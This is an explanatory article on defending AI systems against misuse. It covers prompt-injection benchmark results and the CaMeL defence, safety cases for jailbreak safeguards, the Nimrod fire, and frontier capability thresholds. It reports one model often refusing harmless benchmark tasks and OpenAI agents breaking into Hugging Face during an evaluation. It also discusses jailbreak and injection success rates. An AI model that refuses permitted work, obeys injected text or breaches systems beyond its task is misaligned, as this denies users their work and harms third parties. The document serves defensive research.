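| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
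| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% |

Without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, but more than a third succeeded against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Training against prompt injections probably explains part of the improvement, but the two models differ in many other ways. Attacks can also fail because a model is unable to carry out the attackers' instructions. This may be true of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed few harmless tasks.

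Refusals can also block harmless work. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, so it completed fewer of them than GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less in ordinary use.

They also caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the benchmark's attacks, which did not adapt to the model. In a large public competition, attackers who did adapt found successful injections against every leading model tested. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent. They may not even need to look, since if an injection works on 1 per cent of assistants and an attacker emails it to 10,000 people, about 100 of them lose data.

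For GPT-5.5, CaMeL prevented no attacks on this benchmark, and it would have made the agent noticeably less useful on the maintenance tasks. CaMeL may still be worth using for an agent that handles payments or medical records, because its protection doesn't depend on the model having seen a similar injection. The planning model never reads the attacker's text, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. An agent that only summarises public web pages has little private data to protect, and the main danger is a false summary. Limits on actions don't prevent that, so the agent's developer has to rely on training.

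## Safety cases and capability thresholds

Permission limits do little when a model's answers are themselves dangerous, since a chatbot with no tools could still explain how to make a weapon. A developer who blocks only reported jailbreaks doesn't know how many others would work. Safety cases and capability thresholds are two ways to prepare for attacks nobody has described. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

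### Arguing that no route is open

Britain introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in such industries start writing a safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer starts from a stated harm, such as an amateur releasing a dangerous pathogen, and must argue that every route to that harm through the model is closed, or so difficult that the remaining risk is acceptable. A route nobody has examined is a gap in the argument, even if nobody has used it. If a red team reports five jailbreaks and the developer blocks all five, the developer has answered every attack anyone raised but has not shown that other routes are closed.

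The simplest argument is that the model can't help an attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out this "inability" argument for cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways the model could cause serious harm, chooses tasks to stand in for each, defines the test conditions and explains how the results support the main claim. For example, a practice network might stand in for a company's real one. A model's failure to break in is good evidence only if testers gave it the tools and the number of attempts that a real attacker would have.

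*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that a model has not crossed any of a series of "red lines". Once a model crosses one, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk low.

### An example for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such an argument for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The table simplifies the argument and adds a doubt about each claim.

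| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't raise the risk of a stated harm above a set limit | The four claims below | The risk estimate uses very uncertain numbers |
| It can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one route | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities | The experts may have missed a route |
| Safeguards keep the risk from that route below the limit | The time a red team needs to get harmful requests answered | Real attackers may ask for different things |
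| The developer will correct a dangerous weakness within a month | Continuous testing and a written policy | Some attacks take less than a month |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments | The developer may change its policy |

To turn the red team's results into a risk estimate, Clymer and colleagues use a formula:

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

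The average accounts for how long different people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up some of that time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt the harm. Five give up after 10 weeks and five after 30. Without the assistant, those in the first group have no chance of success and those in the second have a 1 per cent chance each, which gives 0.05 expected successes a year. With an unprotected assistant, the chances rise to 2 and 10 per cent, which gives 0.6 expected successes a year.

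Suppose that safeguards force users to spend two weeks on jailbreaking for every week of useful help. Someone who persists for 30 weeks gets 10 weeks of help and has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, while someone who stops after 10 weeks gets about three weeks of help, which we assume is too little to succeed. The total is 0.1 successes a year, so the protected assistant adds 0.05 to the original risk, compared with 0.55 for the unprotected one. The protected assistant is therefore acceptable if the developer's limit is an extra 0.1.

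This argument can hold without broad fixes if attackers take long enough to find the next jailbreak. The hypothetical developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data every day, and some of the resulting fixes may be narrow. Apart from these daily updates, the developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, so the tests better measure how the safeguards handle unfamiliar attacks.

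Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still had weeks of work left, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. They left open how to handle harms that an attacker could cause much faster.

### Scenarios as routes and tests

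The developer still needs attack scenarios to write the safety case, because someone has to list the possible routes before arguing that only one matters. In the invented example, suppose the assistant also adds 0.08 successes a year through a route the experts overlooked. The true increase is then 0.13, which is over the limit, even though the developer's measurements are all correct. The red team wouldn't discover this, because all its test requests concern the listed route.

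The tests are based on scenarios too. Experts write the harmful requests with a particular attacker in mind, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The safety case doesn't cover a well-funded laboratory.

When there are many routes to a harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing one that is especially easy or especially close to harmless use. If users can't get the model's help with that route, they probably can't get it with the others. But it is hard to know which request is easiest, as Wang and colleagues found when a barely disguised question about one type of bomb got past their retrained models.

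A safety case can at least require somebody to defend the claim that the list of scenarios is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight main claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient". An outside reviewer can challenge that claim directly, whereas a plain list of scenarios doesn't commit its writer to having found them all. The report also acknowledges that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

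### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official investigation, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers".

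The safety case did list the fire hazard, but nobody had properly assessed it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire involving the hot pipe's duct, was both.

Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that people working on the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They also had warnings from earlier incidents. Paying more attention to those incidents might have prevented the fire, so the Nimrod case is poor evidence that concrete scenarios distract defenders.

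Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases in general. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) points out that certification schemes differ greatly in the evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among Leveson's main objections. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and to interpret unclear results favourably. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to make the system safe.

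Regulators may adopt the same outlook as the company whose safety case they read. In a 2014 mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes*, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if this problem is so serious, it doesn't badly affect the engineers whom the US aviation regulator authorises to approve aircraft designs. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, citing research in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* which found that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

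Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that one could ask the same questions about any safety activity. Even so, confirmation bias is a particular problem for an argument that no attack will work, whereas a working exploit is much harder to explain away.

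### Review, doubts and hazards

Independent review of every safety case could answer the critics only if reviewers had enough access to find problems and enough authority to stop an unsafe system from going into use. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, and its safety case was still nearly worthless.

AI developers are still working out how to arrange outside review. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. At Anthropic, external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, but its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

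*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* offers a second reply, that a good case also includes reasons the system might be unsafe. Engineers can list under each claim what would make it false. For example, one claim in the misuse case is that the red team is more skilled than a typical novice attacker. The red team's greater skill wouldn't help if novices could buy a jailbreak from an expert. Clymer and colleagues anticipate this by having the developer search black markets and buy jailbreaks that a novice could afford.

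The open entry for hazard H73 shows that recording a doubt isn't enough. The developer also needs a rule against releasing the system while any serious doubt is unresolved.

Engineers can also begin with hazards instead of the conclusion that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted people to remember that safety cases are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". For a chatbot, engineers might start with the release of a pathogen and work backwards through what an attacker would need, including materials, skills and the model's help. This could reveal routes that a list of jailbreaks would miss. But people reasoning backwards also overlook branches, as the experiments with incomplete fault trees found.

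### Capability thresholds in late 2026

With a capability threshold, the developer measures what a model can do and adds safeguards if the model's capabilities cross a set level, whether or not anyone has reported an attack. For example, if tests show that a model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon, the developer has to install classifiers, restrict access and protect the model from theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' policies and finds that most include thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

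The three best-known frameworks differ in what they measure and what they require.

| Developer | Framework in force | Levels | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Four thresholds, covering known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | Dropped its unconditional promise to pause; revised two thresholds |
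| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for tracked abilities, including biology and cybersecurity | First model at a Critical level; began rewriting the framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "Critical" levels, with lower "Tracked" levels in some areas | Added the Tracked levels; raised a security standard |

Anthropic's policy changed the most. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment to pause development if the company couldn't provide those safeguards in time.

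Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February (Anthropic, 2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic now promises to follow those industry recommendations only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

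Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also no longer gives fixed lists of controls for future models. Above the lowest weapons threshold, for instance, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In effect, the threshold determines when a developer should produce a safety case.

Google DeepMind also combines the two methods. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* (ConductAtlas) reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. In April 2026, the company added Tracked levels to its framework, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a Critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk) adds that the new security standard for misuse risks includes protection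 against insiders and well-resourced groups.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before a model rated High is deployed and, for a model rated Critical, during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model rated Critical, for its cybersecurity abilities. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI based the rating on these abilities, so the safeguards requirement doesn't depend on which flaw an attacker might use.

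A specific incident had already led OpenAI to reconsider its general rules. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

Developers can also act without waiting for a threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company's policy allows it to pause even when no rule requires it.

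A threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards, but not how broad later fixes will be. A company can install the classifiers its policy calls for and then block reported jailbreaks one prompt at a time.

### How scenarios become thresholds

Developers derive thresholds from attack scenarios. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on a scenario in which a team with, for example, millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates designs, tests and releases a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold when it could replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the definition "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

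A scenario may have no threshold if nobody considers it or a developer decides to exclude it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI treats them as one of its main risks. A model could therefore become much better at cyberattacks without crossing any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic does have separate cyber safeguards, which *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends to new ways of breaking widely used encryption.

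OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2025, the second version left persuasion out because OpenAI decided it didn't meet the new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found that reasoning unconvincing.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking an ability can also exclude real dangers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the possible harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A severe danger that nobody can yet measure would not meet these criteria, though OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* provides separate research categories for emerging abilities.

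Setting thresholds without a clear scenario is difficult too. Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In 2024 it concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't call for stronger safeguards, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint for further testing.

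Even a well-defined scenario can be hard to measure. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One test is whether AI has helped to double the rate of progress. Suppose AI tools make researchers twice as productive, but other sources of progress decline so that the overall rate stays the same. That wouldn't cross the threshold under the July version.

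### Evidence on routes that lists miss

Thresholds can lead developers to act before an attack happens. In June 2025, as its models approached the High capability threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests. But OpenAI was already tracking biological weapons as a risk, so this isn't evidence that thresholds reveal unknown attack routes.

Better testing has a similar limit. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company's automated red-teaming system met the goal of matching or exceeding all the participants in its bug bounties at finding jailbreaks. The comparison covered bug bounties for biological-weapons classifiers. A system like this can find more ways past a known safeguard, but it won't reveal a danger for which the company has no safeguard.

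In 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that models were far enough from its thresholds, partly because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks". The concern is sensible, but the company didn't report a comparison showing that the new approach missed fewer risks.

Researchers could test this by giving three groups of analysts the same AI system. One group would list attack scenarios, another would write a safety case, and the third would set capability thresholds. A separate team would collect routes to harm without showing them to the analysts. The researchers would count how many of these routes each group's safeguards blocked and measure how much legitimate use the safeguards prevented. They could also check whether developers' earlier safety documents covered the routes used in past incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in.
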